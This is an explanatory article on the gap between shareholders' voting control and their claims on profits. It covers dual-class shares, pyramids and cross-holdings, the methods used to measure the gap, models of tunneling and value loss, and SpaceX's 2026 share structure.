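# The wedge between control rights and cash-flow rights and what it predicts

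## Votes, profits and the gap between them

A share in a company normally gives its holder a vote, mainly on who sits on the board of directors, and a proportionate part of the profits. Economists call the power to decide what a company does *control rights*, and they usually measure it as the share of votes a holder can direct. *Cash-flow rights* are the share of the company's profits and losses that ultimately goes to that holder. The two shares can differ, sometimes by a lot, and the gap between them is called the *wedge*. Financial economists have extensively studied whether a wide wedge predicts lower company value, and whether people who control companies without owning much of them divert money from the other shareholders.

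Under "one share, one vote" there is no wedge. At the end of 1995, for example, Bill Gates owned 23.7% of Microsoft's shares and had 23.7% of its votes. Peter Munk, the founder of the Canadian mining company Barrick Gold, had 79.7% of the votes but only 7.3% of the capital of Horsham, the holding company through which he ran Barrick. Both cases come from *Corporate Ownership Around the World* (La Porta, Lopez-de-Silanes and Shleifer, 1998), which traced the owners of large companies in 27 countries. Researchers measure the wedge either as a difference, which was about 72 percentage points for Munk, or as a ratio, which was about eleven to one.

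A shareholder can control a company with much less than half the votes if thousands of small investors hold the rest and rarely act together. La Porta and colleagues treat anyone with more than 20% of the votes as a controlling shareholder, and they also try a 10% threshold. Everyone else is called a minority shareholder. Together, the minority shareholders may own most of the company, but they lack the votes to overrule the controller.

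### Three ways to create a wedge

The simplest way to separate votes from profits is to issue dual-class shares, which are two or more kinds of share with different numbers of votes. If a founder keeps 10 shares with ten votes each and the public buys 90 shares with one vote each, the founder has 100 of the 190 votes, or 53%, but only 10% of the profits. The gap is usually smaller in practice. Bebchuk, Kraakman and Triantis (2000), in *Stock Pyramids, Cross-Ownership, and Dual Class Equity*, cite a sample of American dual-class companies in which the median insider group had 56.9% of the votes and 24% of the claims on profits. But the gap can also be far larger. Investor, the main holding company of Sweden's Wallenberg family, had about 95% of the votes in the appliance maker Electrolux with less than 7% of the equity.

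A pyramid needs only ordinary shares. One holder controls a company, which controls a second company, and so on down. Control survives the trip, because whoever runs the top company decides how it votes its shares in the next one. The claim on profits shrinks at each step, because outside shareholders at every level take their part. With 50% at each of three levels, the controller commands the bottom company with 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5% of its profits. In Hong Kong in the mid-1990s the Li Ka-shing family owned 35% of Cheung Kong, which owned 43.9% of Hutchison Whampoa, so about 15% of Hutchison's profits belonged to the family through that chain. (How many of Hutchison's *votes* to credit to the family is less obvious, and researchers have competing rules for it.)

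Cross-holdings are shares that companies in one group own in each other. Suppose a controller owns 10% of each of two companies, and each company owns 41% of the other. The controller decides how both companies vote, and so directs 51% of the votes in each. Bebchuk and colleagues give the controller's cash-flow rights in this symmetrical case as

s / (1 − h)

where s is the controller's direct stake and h is the fraction that the sister company holds. Here that is 0.10 / 0.59, or about 17%. The division by 1 − h is there because money paid on cross-held shares only circulates inside the group. In the end all of it goes to whoever holds the other 59%. Actual groups are messier. Thailand's Charoen Pokphand group directly owned just 9% of a company called Bangkok Agro-Industrial, but its affiliate CP Feedmill owned another 60%, and Bangkok Agro-Industrial owned 5% of CP Feedmill in return.

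Controllers often combine these devices. The Wallenberg group had 43.1% of the votes and 32.8% of the capital in Incentive, which in turn had 32.8% of the votes and 24.3% of the capital in the engineering firm ABB. Through this chain, the group held about 8% of ABB's capital (32.8% of 24.3%), while the chain carried nearly a third of ABB's votes. Bebchuk and colleagues prove that either a pyramid or cross-holdings can be designed to bring the controller's share of profits as close to zero as desired while leaving control complete.

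### From scattered owners to controlling families

For most of the twentieth century, economists worried about a different gap, the one between a company's owners and its managers. In *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means described large American companies whose shares were spread among small investors. No investor had enough at stake to watch the professional managers closely, so the managers ran the companies and in practice answered to nobody. Two generations of scholars who studied corporations started from this description.

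La Porta and colleagues checked how many of the 20 largest listed companies in each of 27 mostly rich countries were "widely held", meaning that they had no controlling shareholder, as Berle and Means had described. Where a major shareholder was itself a company, they traced its owners in turn until they reached a family, a state, or an institution with no controller of its own. With the threshold for control set at 20% of the votes, 36% of the companies were widely held, while families controlled 30% and states 18%. All 20 British companies were widely held, as were 18 of the 20 Japanese and 16 of the 20 American ones. Hardly any were widely held in Argentina, Greece, Austria, Hong Kong, Portugal, Israel and Belgium.

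These averages count Argentina as heavily as the United States, although most of the world's stock market value lay in the countries where Berle and Means were right. La Porta and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that nobody can understand corporate governance in most countries without seeing how exceptional the widely held company is. That seems fair, particularly as several of their choices favored Berle and Means. Their main sample consisted of very large companies in rich countries, where one would most expect scattered ownership. Among medium-sized companies (those worth a little over $500 million), the widely held share fell to 24%, and families controlled 45%. They also coded ownership cautiously. For example, they counted Barrick Gold as widely held on the 20% threshold because Horsham had only 16.3% of its votes, although they remarked that Munk evidently controlled it.

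The study also shifted attention from managers to controlling shareholders. In at least 69% of the family-controlled companies, a family member was chief executive or held a post such as chairman, so ownership and management were mostly no longer separate. Of the companies with a controlling shareholder, 75% had no second large shareholder who might have restrained the first. La Porta and colleagues concluded that the main conflict in large companies around the world is between controlling and minority shareholders, rather than between managers and owners in general.

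### What the controller stands to gain

Private benefits of control are gains that the controller does not share with the other owners. Some, such as the prestige of running a famous firm, are hard to object to. Others come out of the company's funds. *Tunneling* means moving money or assets out of a company to benefit its controller at the other owners' expense. For example, the controller might have the company buy supplies at an inflated price from a business that the controller owns outright.

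The wedge matters because it sets the controller's share of the cost when money is taken from the company. In the three-level pyramid, the controller has 12.5% of the bottom company's profits, so moving $100 from that company into the controller's own pocket costs the controller $12.50 as a shareholder and nets $87.50. With a 60% stake, the same transfer would net only $40, and a modest risk of lawsuits or a damaged reputation might be enough to deter the controller. This is why La Porta and colleagues write that the controller's ownership of cash flow reduces the incentive to expropriate but does not remove it.

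*Disentangling the Incentive and Entrenchment Effects of Large Shareholdings* (Claessens, Djankov and colleagues, 2002) distinguishes two ways a controlling shareholder affects a company's value. The *incentive effect* is the controller's stronger motive to raise that value when more of the profits are the controller's own, so value should rise with the controller's cash-flow rights. The *entrenchment effect* is the harm done when a controller has enough votes to be safe from removal or correction, so value should fall as control rights grow, most of all where cash-flow rights lag far behind. In a company with one share, one vote, control rights and cash-flow rights rise together, so a researcher who sees value change with a large holding cannot easily tell which effect is responsible. Most American companies are of this kind or have no large shareholder. The two effects are easier to separate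 in companies with a wedge, which is a large part of why researchers turned to East Asia and continental Europe for data.

"Value" in these studies usually means *Tobin's q*, a company's market value divided by what it would cost to replace its assets. A q of 1.4 means that investors pay $1.40 for each dollar of assets. Replacement cost is hard to determine, so most researchers divide by the value of the assets in the company's accounts instead. Claessens and colleagues did this for eight East Asian economies because replacement data were mostly missing and the economies had different rules for writing down old equipment. In 1996, the median q in their sample was 1.43 in Malaysia and 1.00 in South Korea. q suits this question because share prices come from trading among outside investors, who should pay less for a company if they expect its controller to divert its wealth to himself. But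 q also rises with growth prospects and varies considerably between industries, so a low q is not by itself a sign of tunneling.

### How common wedges are

Gaps between votes and cash-flow rights were very common in East Asia by the late 1990s. *The separation of ownership and control in East Asian Corporations* (Claessens, Djankov and Lang, 2000) examined 2,980 companies in nine countries and found that votes frequently exceeded cash-flow rights in all nine, through pyramids and cross-holdings. The gap was widest in family-controlled companies and in small ones. More than two-thirds of the companies had a single controlling shareholder.

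Who controlled the companies varied from place to place. The 2002 study by Claessens and colleagues covers 1,301 of these companies, excluding Japan, financial firms and regulated utilities. The table shows the percentage of companies under each type of controller in 1996, using 20% of the votes as the threshold for control.

| Economy | No controlling shareholder | Family | State | Widely held company or financial institution |
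|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong | 8 | 69 | 1 | 23 |
| Indonesia | 6 | 70 | 8 | 16 |
| South Korea | 41 | 52 | 0 | 7 |
| Malaysia | 11 | 70 | 11 | 9 |
| Philippines | 19 | 45 | 1 | 34 |
| Singapore | 9 | 53 | 24 | 14 |
| Taiwan | 29 | 47 | 1 | 24 |
| Thailand | 6 | 68 | 5 | 20 |
| All eight | 18 | 60 | 6 | 16 |

The 41% figure for South Korea probably overstates the share of Korean companies that lacked a controller. Many companies in the big Korean business groups (legally separate companies under one controller) were unlisted, and the researchers could not trace votes held through them. Dual-class shares were rare in the region. Only 43 of the 1,301 companies had them, and 37 of those were in South Korea.

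Ownership in Western Europe looks more mixed. Faccio and Lang, in *The ultimate ownership of Western European corporations* (2002), traced 5,232 companies in 13 countries and found that 37% were widely held and 44% were under family control. Widely held companies were more important in Britain and Ireland, and family-controlled ones on the continent. Dual-class shares and pyramids added to the power of the largest shareholders, but the gap between ownership and control was large in only a few countries, so controlling families often owned a large share of the company.

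*One Share, One Vote* (Adams and Ferreira, 2007) reports a survey of 464 companies in 16 European countries, 44% of which used at least one mechanism that gave some holders a larger share of the votes than of the profits. Pyramids appeared in 27% of the companies and dual-class shares in 24%. Both were more common in Sweden, at 48% and 59%. In Belgium, 34% of companies had pyramids and none had shares with multiple votes. The survey found pyramids in only 3% of British companies, but Bennedsen and Nielsen, who studied more than four thousand European companies, found them in 22% of British companies and dual-class shares in another quarter. Adams and Ferreira suspect that the difference comes from the many small companies in the larger sample, which would match the East Asian finding that wedges are widest in small firms.

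In the United States the usual device is dual-class shares. About 6% of roughly seven thousand listed companies had them between 1995 and 2002, as did about 12% of a sample of the very largest. Most of these numbers are now more than twenty years old, and the mix has changed since. Dual-class shares were already becoming less popular in parts of Europe when Adams and Ferreira wrote, while a growing number of American technology founders have adopted them.

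## How the gap is measured

In a company with one founder and two classes of share, the prospectus usually contains nearly everything needed to calculate the wedge. In a pyramid, researchers have to trace the shares to their ultimate owner, calculate how much of the profit reaches that owner, and decide how many votes to credit them with. Researchers largely agree about the profits, but they disagree about the votes enough to change which companies appear to have a wedge.

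### Tracing the owners

The immediate shareholders of a large company are mostly other companies, foundations and financial institutions, so researchers trace each stake up to its ultimate holder, as La Porta and colleagues did. Claessens and colleagues treat people related by blood or marriage as one holder, which assumes that they vote together.

Unrelated shareholders sometimes agree to vote together too, and in Belgium they have to disclose these agreements. Chapelle (2005), in *Separation Between Ownership and Control*, measured voting power in the country's listed companies in 1999 with and without them. The largest single stake averaged 42% of the votes, but the largest voting block averaged 50%. So whether the typical company had a majority holder depended on whether one counted the agreements. One block, in the holding company Almanij, had 49 members. Chapelle warns that these agreements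 can be temporary and may not survive bad times.

Unlisted companies make the gap harder to measure. At the end of 1996, the Korean groups Hyundai, Samsung and Lucky-Goldstar had 149 affiliated companies between them, of which only 41 were listed. Claessens and colleagues had data only on listed companies in East Asia, so they had to assume that someone outside the family controlled any unlisted company that held shares in a listed one. That assumption was sometimes wrong. For example, the unlisted Samsung Life Insurance owned part of Samsung Corporation, and the same family controlled both.

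Suppose a family owns 10% of a listed company directly and 30% of an unlisted insurer that holds another 15% of the company. If the family controls the insurer, it directs 25% of the company's votes and has a claim on 14.5% of its profits. A researcher without the insurer's ownership data would record 10% for both and find no wedge. Such errors will tend to hide wedges and will be most common in groups with the most complex ownership. *Beyond cash flow and voting rights* (Almeida, Park and colleagues, 2008) largely avoided the problem because Korea's Fair Trade Commission had required the biggest groups to report their complete ownership, including private companies, since the mid-1990s. Academics can rarely get such data elsewhere.

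### Following a dollar of dividends

Along a single ownership chain, cash-flow rights are the product of the stakes. In an example from Claessens and colleagues, a family owns 11% of firm A, which owns 21% of firm B. The family's share of B's profits is 0.11 × 0.21, or about 2.3%. If several chains lead to the same company, cash-flow rights are the sum of the products.

With cross-holdings the chains never end, but the sum still converges. In the earlier example, the controller owns 10% of each of two companies, and each company owns 41% of the other. If the first company pays out a dollar, the controller gets 10 cents and the sister company gets 41. If the sister then pays that out, the controller gets another 4.1 cents and the first company gets back 16.8 cents, which it pays out in turn, and so on. The controller's receipts of 10 + 4.1 + 1.7 + 0.7 + … cents approach 16.9 cents, matching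 the 17% that the formula for symmetrical cross-holdings gives.

Brioschi and colleagues published a general version of this calculation in 1989, and it works for any number of companies. Let *f* be the list of the controller's direct stakes. Let *A* be a square table in which the entry in row *i* and column *j* is company *i*'s stake in company *j*. The controller receives f′ in the first round of dividends, f′A in the second, f′A² in the third, and so the list *u* of ultimate cash-flow rights is

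u′ = f′(I + A + A² + …) = f′(I − A)⁻¹

where *I* is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Inverting I − A is the many-company equivalent of dividing by 1 − h. The companies need not actually pay dividends, because a dollar that stays inside a company belongs to the same people in the same proportions. Chapelle applied a close relative of this formula to a table with 1,125 rows and columns, made up of 140 listed Belgian companies, their 585 direct and indirect shareholders, and 400 other companies in which any of these held shares.

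The rounds of dividends also show how deep in a group a company sits. Almeida and colleagues define a company's *position* as the average number of steps its profits take to reach the family, weighted by the amount arriving at each step. A company the family owns directly has position 1, and one the family owns entirely through a single intermediary has position 2. Two companies can have the same wedge but different positions.

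### Counting the votes

Votes do not shrink along a chain as profits do, so they need a separate rule. The most common is the *weakest-link rule*, which sets the holder's control rights equal to the smallest stake in the chain. The family owns 11% of A, which owns 21% of B, so Claessens and colleagues credit the family with 11% of B's votes. The rationale is that the family's control of B is only as secure as its control of A, since an outsider who bought another 11% of A would have an equal claim to direct A's votes in B.

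La Porta and colleagues used a different rule, as do Korean regulators. Once they decide that the family controls A, they count all of A's votes in B as the family's, which gives the family 21% of B's votes. The wedge reported for Hong Kong's Hutchison Whampoa therefore depends on which rule is used. The Li family had 15% of Hutchison's profits under either rule, but it had 35% of the votes by the weakest link, which was its stake in Cheung Kong, and 43.9% by the other rule.

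Chapelle instead bases control on majority voting. She replaces every direct stake above 50% with 100%, sets the stakes of the other shareholders in that company to zero, leaves all other stakes unchanged, and runs the matrix calculation on the altered table. She then divides the resulting control by ownership. Under this rule, a holder with 51% of one company that owns 51% of another has complete control of the second with 26% of its profits. But the Li family would have only 15% of the control of Hutchison, and no wedge, because neither of its links was a majority. Among 315 Belgian companies, the median ratio of control to ownership was 1.38 and the highest was 11.09. Chapelle found these ratios surprisingly low for a country with so many pyramids. They may be low partly because her rule gives no extra weight to control through a large minority stake.

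The weakest link works well enough where groups are simple, as Faccio and Lang found most of them to be in Western Europe. It breaks down when several chains lead to one company. Almeida and colleagues illustrate this with a family that owns 40% of company 1, 50% of company 2 and 5% of company 3. Company 1 owns 30% of company 2 and 60% of company 3, and company 2 owns another 30% of company 3. The family can reach company 3 in four ways:

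- directly, with 5%
- through company 1, where the weakest link is 40%
- through company 2, where it is 30%
- through company 1 and then company 2, where it is again 30%

The rule requires adding these up, and the total is 105% of the votes. Company 2's block of shares has gone in twice.

Circular ownership makes the gap even harder to measure. If two companies own shares in each other, the family's weakest link to the first depends on its link to the second, which depends on its link to the first, so there are infinitely many ownership chains to add.

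Almeida and colleagues propose the *critical control threshold* as a replacement. Pick some percentage T, and say that the family controls a company if it can direct at least T of the votes, counting its own shares and those held by other companies it controls. Start by supposing that it controls the whole group. Strike out any company where it falls short, recount without that company's votes, and repeat until no more drop out. Call the surviving set C(T). A company's critical control threshold is the highest T at which it survives:

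CCᵢ = max { T : i ∈ C(T) }

In the three-company group, all three survive at T = 40%. Just above that, company 1 drops out, because the family owns only 40% of it. This removes a 60% block from the family's votes in company 3 and leaves 35%, so company 3 drops out too, which makes company 3's threshold 40%. In a simple pyramid, this method gives the same answer as the weakest link. For the two companies that own 41% of each other, it gives 51%, as a direct count of votes would suggest.

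The critical control threshold solves the arithmetic problem, but it is closer to a measure of how secure the family's control is than to a share of votes, since 40% is the stake an outsider would need to buy in company 1 to contest control of company 3. The family's share of company 3's profits is the sum of the products along the four chains, 5 + 24 + 15 + 3.6 = 47.6%. Subtracting that share from the threshold gives a negative wedge of about 8 percentage points. However, the family and the companies it controls cast 95% of the votes in company 3, and using that figure instead of the threshold gives a positive wedge of about 47 points.

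The choice of measure also matters in real groups. In the median company of the large Korean family groups between 1998 and 2004, the family had 13% of the cash-flow rights. Its control rights were 68% when measured as the sum of all votes held by the family and its companies, but only 30% when measured by the critical control threshold.

### Difference, ratio, or yes and no

Most researchers combine the two numbers by subtracting or dividing, while others record only whether there is a gap. The table compares firm B, the invented company in the example above whose controller has 60% of the votes and 40% of the profits, with SpaceX, the rocket and AI company run by Elon Musk, which listed on Nasdaq in June 2026.

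| Company | Votes | Profits | Difference (points) | Ratio | Any wedge? | Difference with a 20% cutoff for control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm B | 11% | 2.3% | 8.7 | 4.8 | Yes | None |
| 60/40 company | 60% | 40% | 20 | 1.5 | Yes | 20 |
| SpaceX | 82% | about 42% | about 40 | about 2.0 | Yes | about 40 |

By difference, firm B has the smallest wedge of the three. By ratio it has easily the largest.

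The ratio seems to rank the first two companies correctly by how tempted their controllers are to divert money. The family would bear only 2.3% of the cost of anything taken from firm B, against 40% for the controller of the second company. But a family with 11% of the votes may not be able to take anything. The difference crudely allows for this, because it can never exceed 11 points for a holder with 11% of the votes, however small its share of the profits.

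The ratio is also sensitive to small errors when the stake is small. If the family's share of the profits were 1.3% instead of 2.3%, the difference would rise by one percentage point, but the ratio would jump from 4.8 to 8.5. An error of that size is quite possible in data with missing companies. The ratio is undefined for a controller with no stake.

A yes/no measure is less exposed to such errors, but it treats a gap of one point the same as a gap of 50. Claessens and colleagues, who mainly used the difference, also tried two yes/no measures. One recorded whether votes exceeded cash-flow rights at all, and the other whether the gap was above the median among companies that had one. The second keeps some information about size, but it makes a company's score depend on which other companies are in the sample. None of these choices is obviously best, but Adams and Ferreira (2026) point out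 in *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms* that estimates of the wedge's effect on company value have been sensitive to them.

### SpaceX's shares

SpaceX has no pyramid above it, so its gap should be easy to measure. The public bought Class A shares with one vote each. Musk and a few insiders hold Class B shares with ten votes each, and both classes receive the same dividends. According to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed nine days before trading began, Musk would have 82.4% of the votes after the listing.

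Musk's share of SpaceX's profits is harder to establish. Adams and Ferreira put it at about 42%, the same figure Fortune (2026) reported before the listing, alongside 79% of the votes. But The Standard's *Musk discloses 48.4pc stake in SpaceX in regulatory filing* (2026) gives a higher figure for June 30.

Much of the disagreement is over which shares to count. Musk holds 1.3 billion restricted Class B shares, which are a sort of wedge by themselves because he can vote them now but will fully own them only if he meets performance and other conditions. He also has options on another 350 million. On the share counts in the prospectus, he already owns about 36% of the company outright. Adding the restricted shares brings this to 46%, and adding the options as well brings it to 48%. The difference between his share of the votes and his share of the profits therefore falls from about 46 points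 to 37, and the ratio from 2.3 to 1.8.

Musk's percentage of the votes also understates how firmly he controls SpaceX. Under the terms in the company's filing, Class B holders vote separately to elect 51% of the directors, and only they can remove Musk from the board or from his posts as chairman and chief executive. Anyone with a majority of the Class B shares can therefore choose most of the board. The other Class B holders have so few shares that Musk could sell nearly all of his, keep 3% or 4% of the company with roughly a fifth of the total votes, and still elect a majority of the directors. The usual measures start from a percentage of votes, so they would miss most of this control.

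### How many votes make a controller

All of these methods need a cutoff below which a holder does not count as a controller. With a 10% cutoff, the family's 11% of firm A gives it control of A and, through A, of firm B, so B has a wedge. With a 20% cutoff and the same shareholdings, the family does not count as controlling A, and A is classed as widely held. Since A owns 21% of B directly, it becomes B's controlling shareholder, and B has no wedge because A has 21% of both the votes and the profits.

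The choice of cutoff can greatly change how many companies in a sample have a controlling shareholder. Claessens and colleagues found that only 4% of their 1,301 East Asian companies had none at a 10% cutoff, compared with 18% at a 20% cutoff and 77% at a 40% cutoff. In Hong Kong, the share of companies controlled by families fell from 69% at the 20% cutoff to 20% at the 40% cutoff. Claessens and colleagues used 10% for their main analysis, mostly because other studies did. A low cutoff suits companies whose remaining shares are widely scattered, but it also counts some shareholders as controlling when a rival could outvote them.

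A shareholder's power to decide outcomes can differ from its share of the votes. If three holders have 45%, 35% and 20%, any two can outvote the third, so the smallest has as much influence as the largest. Eklund and Poulsen (2010) accounted for this in *One Share-One Vote: New Empirical Evidence*, a study of 2,868 European companies, and found that the largest shareholder could be sure of winning every simple-majority vote in 32% of them. Treating 20% of the votes as enough for control would have put the figure at 66%.

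Lawmakers also have to define control. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, judges used to decide case by case whether someone controlled a company. In March 2025 the state enacted Senate Bill 21, which replaced that inquiry with what Fox Rothschild's *Major Revision of Delaware General Corporation Law Upheld by Delaware Supreme Court* describes as a structured test of voting power and rights to appoint the board. A controlling stockholder is now someone who has a majority of the votes or the right to choose a majority of the board. Someone with at least one-third of the votes also qualifies if they have managerial authority and the two together give them power equivalent to a majority holder's. WilmerHale's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of Amendments to Delaware General Corporation Law* (2026) reports that the court upheld the law on February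 27, 2026, including its application to past transactions.

Delaware's one-third minimum is well above the cutoffs that most researchers use. A founder who runs a company with 30% of its votes is a controlling shareholder under La Porta and colleagues' definition, but not under the Delaware statute unless the founder can also choose most of the board. The statutory test also excludes cash-flow rights, so a holder with 60% of the votes has the same legal status with a 60% share of the profits as with 4%. Musk would easily meet the Delaware test, but it doesn't apply to SpaceX because SpaceX is a Texas corporation.

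## What the theory predicts

Some economic models predict how much money a controller with a small share of the profits will take from a company, and what else may go wrong. In other models, a wedge benefits the outside shareholders, so theory alone does not settle whether wedges lower company value.

### How much to divert

The standard model comes from La Porta, Lopez-de-Silanes and colleagues, in *Investor Protection and Corporate Valuation* (2002). A single controller has a right to a fraction α of a company's profits. Before the company pays dividends, the controller can divert a fraction s of the profits, for example through a high salary or a cheap personal loan. Much of this is legal in most countries, but it has costs, such as setting up intermediary companies and running legal risks. The cost, c(k, s), increases faster and faster as the controller diverts more. It also increases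 with k, the strength of legal protection for shareholders. For each dollar of profit, the controller gets

α(1 − s) + s − c(k, s)

The first term is the controller's share of the dividends, and the rest is the diverted money minus the cost of diverting it. Another diverted cent gives the controller a cent but takes α of a cent from the controller's own dividends. The controller therefore keeps going until the marginal cost of diversion reaches 1 − α. If the cost is ks²/2, the marginal cost is ks, and the best choice is

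s = (1 − α) / k

With k = 4, a controller who is entitled to half the profits diverts 12.5% of total profits, and one who is entitled to a tenth diverts 22.5%. Doubling k halves both figures.

As the controller's share of profits falls, the damage grows faster than the diversion. When the controller has half the profits, the other shareholders lose 6.25 cents per dollar of profit. Half of that loss goes to the controller, and half is wasted on intermediaries and legal risk. When the controller has a tenth, the others lose about 20 cents, and again half is wasted. Cutting the controller's share from 50% to 10% therefore less than doubles the diversion but more than triples the waste.

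In this model Tobin's q is (1 − s)R, where R is the gross return on each dollar invested. If R is 1.2, q is 1.05 with the 50% controller and 0.93 with the 10% controller. Since q also rises with R, researchers have to compare companies with similar prospects.

La Porta and colleagues also ask whether ownership matters less where the law is strong. With the quadratic cost, it does. Raising the controller's share from 10% to 50% cuts diversion by 10 percentage points when k is 4, but by only 5 points when k is 8. With other cost functions, ownership could matter more or less where the law is strong.

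### What votes add

The model has no variable for votes, which matter here only because they make diversion possible. La Porta and colleagues assume that the controller has complete control, that the company's history fixes α, and that the controller wants the money, which may not be true of every controller.

This makes the wedge an imperfect guide to diversion. Suppose one controller has 55% of the votes and 15% of the profits, and another has 95% and 55%. Both wedges are 40 points, but with k = 4 the first controller diverts about 21% of the profits and the second about 11%. Raising the first controller's votes to 95% would double the wedge without changing the diversion. The model predicts that a small profit share lowers value. A wide wedge is a warning sign because, among equally secure controllers, it accompanies a small profit share.

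*One Share* (Burkart and Lee, 2008) surveys some models in which votes have a larger role. A controller without a majority may have to win over other shareholders by giving them part of the proceeds. If the controller keeps only a fraction β of the net private gain, diversion in the quadratic case falls to (1 − α/β)/k. With k = 4, a controller with 30% of the profits diverts 17.5% if they keep the whole gain and 10% if they have to give away half. The threat of a takeover has a similar effect, since a controller who may soon be replaced has less chance to enjoy the proceeds. In both cases more votes lead to more diversion until the controller has a majority, because control is then safe.

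### Bad projects and oversized companies

A controller can also do harm without diverting profits, by choosing the wrong projects. Bebchuk and colleagues consider a company that can invest in project X or project Y. Y has the higher total value V, but X gives the controller larger private benefits B, which are part of V. The controller's payoff from a project is α(V − B) + B, so the controller picks the worse project, X, whenever

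V(Y) − V(X) < ((1 − α)/α) × (B(X) − B(Y))

Suppose the extra private benefit from X is worth 3% of X's value. A controller who receives half the profits will choose X unless Y is worth over 3% more. A controller who receives a tenth of the profits will choose X unless Y is worth over 27% more.

The table compares this with the diversion model.

| Controller's share of profits | Profits diverted (k = 4) | Largest loss of total value the controller accepts for $1 of extra private benefit |
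|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | $1 |
| 25% | 18.75% | $3 |
| 10% | 22.5% | $9 |
| 5% | 23.75% | $19 |
| 1% | 24.75% | $99 |

As the controller's share approaches zero, diversion levels off at 25% because taking more becomes too expensive, but the loss the controller will accept from a bad project grows without limit. A controller with 1% of the profits could therefore be far more dangerous than one with 10% if bad projects are the main problem, but should be about equally dangerous if diversion is.

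The factor (1 − α)/α also applies to decisions about the company's size. If owning an asset gives the controller private benefits worth 5% of its value, a controller with half the profits will sell it only for at least 5% more than it is worth, and one with a tenth will require at least 45% more. Bebchuk and colleagues therefore expect companies with wide wedges to hoard cash and grow into conglomerates. The same factor applies to a sale of the whole company when the law entitles all shareholders to the same price. If private benefits are 10% of the company's value, a controller with a tenth of the profits will refuse any buyer who would not raise that value to at least 1.9 times its current level.

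Actual losses may be smaller than these figures. The inequality gives the largest loss a controller would accept, but the controller can cause a loss that large only if a project that bad, with private benefits attached, is available. If a company's best two projects are always within 2% of each other, choosing between them can never cost more than 2%. Private benefits also cost nothing to take in this model, whereas in the diversion model each extra dollar costs more to take than the last. The other shareholders would gain by paying the controller to choose Y, although thousands of small investors would probably struggle to arrange it.

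Bebchuk and colleagues accept that law could limit the damage, and that reputation could too, because controllers who plan to sell more shares have to worry about the price. They cite a study of South Africa in which controlling shareholders with better reputations tended to hold smaller stakes in companies of this kind. In Russia, investors accused the firm Menatep of stripping profits from the subsidiaries of the oil company Yukos. When Menatep then bought a second oil company, the shares of that company's subsidiary fell sharply.

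The controller's aversion to risk may also keep a company from growing too large. Lan, Wang and Yang (2012), in *Investor Protection, Diversification, Investment, and Tobin’s q*, use the same quadratic cost of diversion but model the company over time, with a controller who cannot spread the risk of owning it. Private benefits grow in proportion to the company but the burden of risk grows faster, so the controller invests too much while the company is small and too little once it is large. This restraint is probably weakest for a controller with a very small stake, who has little to lose if the company fails.

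Debt also lets someone control assets that other people have mostly paid for, but Bebchuk and colleagues think it is usually less harmful. If a company is certain to repay its loans, a controller who owns all the shares bears the full cost of a bad project. Lenders are also paid before shareholders, and their contracts often forbid specific kinds of misconduct. Minority shareholders rarely have such terms.

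### When one share, one vote is best

In 1988 two pairs of economists asked which voting rules give control of a company to whoever would run it best. One pair, Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart, studied a contest in which two parties bid for a company with many small shareholders. Suppose the company has 100 shares. The incumbent would make each share worth $9 and enjoy private benefits of $120. A rival would make each share worth $10 and enjoy private benefits of $50. The rival is the better choice because the total value would be $1,050 under the rival and $1,020 under the incumbent.

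If every share has a vote, the incumbent can pay up to $10.20 a share and the rival up to $10.50, so the rival wins. If only 20 of the shares have votes, neither party needs to buy the other 80, so each can spread its private benefits over just 20 shares. The incumbent can then pay up to $15 a share and the rival only $12.50, so the incumbent wins. The 80 non-voting shares are then worth $9 each instead of $10, but sellers of the voting shares have no reason to care about that loss.

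Harris and Raviv (1988), in *Corporate Governance*, derive conditions under which one share, one vote combined with simple majority rule is best for society. They also show that an entrepreneur would rather put all the profits in one security and all the votes in another. In Grossman and Hart's contest, fewer voting shares can raise the price the winner has to pay, which benefits the seller. So the fact that founders choose a structure is weak evidence that it is efficient.

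These results depend on at least two serious bidders. With a single bidder, each small shareholder prefers to hold out for the full value of a share after the takeover, since one person's decision will not affect the outcome. The bidder then makes nothing on the shares it buys and may not bid. Non-voting shares can help, because a bidder who needs fewer shares ends up with a smaller stake and so diverts more afterwards, which makes the takeover worth attempting. Burkart and Lee report that 62% of American tender offer contests between 1971 and 1990 had only one bid.

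Most companies with a wedge have a controlling shareholder, who has to agree to any sale. Burkart and Lee found in 2008 that existing theory clearly favored one share, one vote for these companies. If the controller's block contains few shares, its price depends mostly on private benefits, and the block may be sold to the wrong buyer or not sold at all.

### Reasons to separate votes from profits

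That conclusion assumes that the buyer and seller know how well each would run the company. Ferreira, Ornelas and Turner (2013), in *Unbundling Ownership and Control*, drop this assumption. An insider controls a company, an outsider might run it better, and each knows only their own ability. If the outsider must buy the insider's shares to take over, the insider has a reason to overstate their value under current management, and the outsider has a reason to understate their value under new management. Some sales that would benefit both sides therefore fall through. If control can change hands without a sale of shares, the two don't have to agree on a price. Both own part of the company and want the abler person in charge, so neither has a reason to misstate their ability.

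A controller with no stake might divert profits, so Ferreira and colleagues require whoever is in charge to hold a minimum stake. The best arrangement then gives a winning outsider only this minimum and leaves the departing insider with the remaining shares plus cash. They also find that good transfers of control are easier when the insider initially owns less. This fits the finding they cite from Bauguess, Slovin and Sushka (2012) that takeovers became much more likely when insiders at closely held companies cut their share of the profits but kept their votes.

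Bebchuk and colleagues predict nearly the opposite, that a controller with a small share of the profits will refuse good offers. The predictions differ because the basic model of Ferreira and colleagues leaves out private benefits. An insider who enjoys running the company has a reason to exaggerate its value even when no shares change hands. Separating control rights from cash-flow rights should therefore help when the main obstacle to a deal is disagreement about the company's value, and hurt when it is the private benefits the controller would lose.

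Private information also matters in companies with scattered owners. In a model by At, Burkart and Lee, which Burkart and Lee summarize, shareholders cannot tell a strong bidder from a weaker one, so they demand the average value from both. If a strong bidder would make each share worth $14 and a weaker one $12, shareholders ask for $13, and the weaker bidder loses $1 on every share it buys. Losing $100 on 100 voting shares may deter it even if it would improve the company, but with only 30 voting shares the loss falls to $30. Making control cheaper also attracts bidders who would make the company worse, so the best number of non-voting shares is usually somewhere in the middle.

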